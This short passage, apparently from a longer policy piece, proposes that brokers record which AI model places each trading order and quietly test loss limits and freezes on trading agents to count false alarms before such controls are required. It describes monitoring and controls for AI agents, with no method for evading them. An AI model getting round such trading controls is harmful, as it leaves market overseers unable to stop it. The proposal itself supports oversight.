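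Brokers could take some steps that would restrict very little trading. They could record which model places each order, and they could test loss limits and freezes in the background, noting when each would have stopped an agent without stopping it. These tests would show how many false alarms the controls cause in real markets before anyone decides whether to require them.
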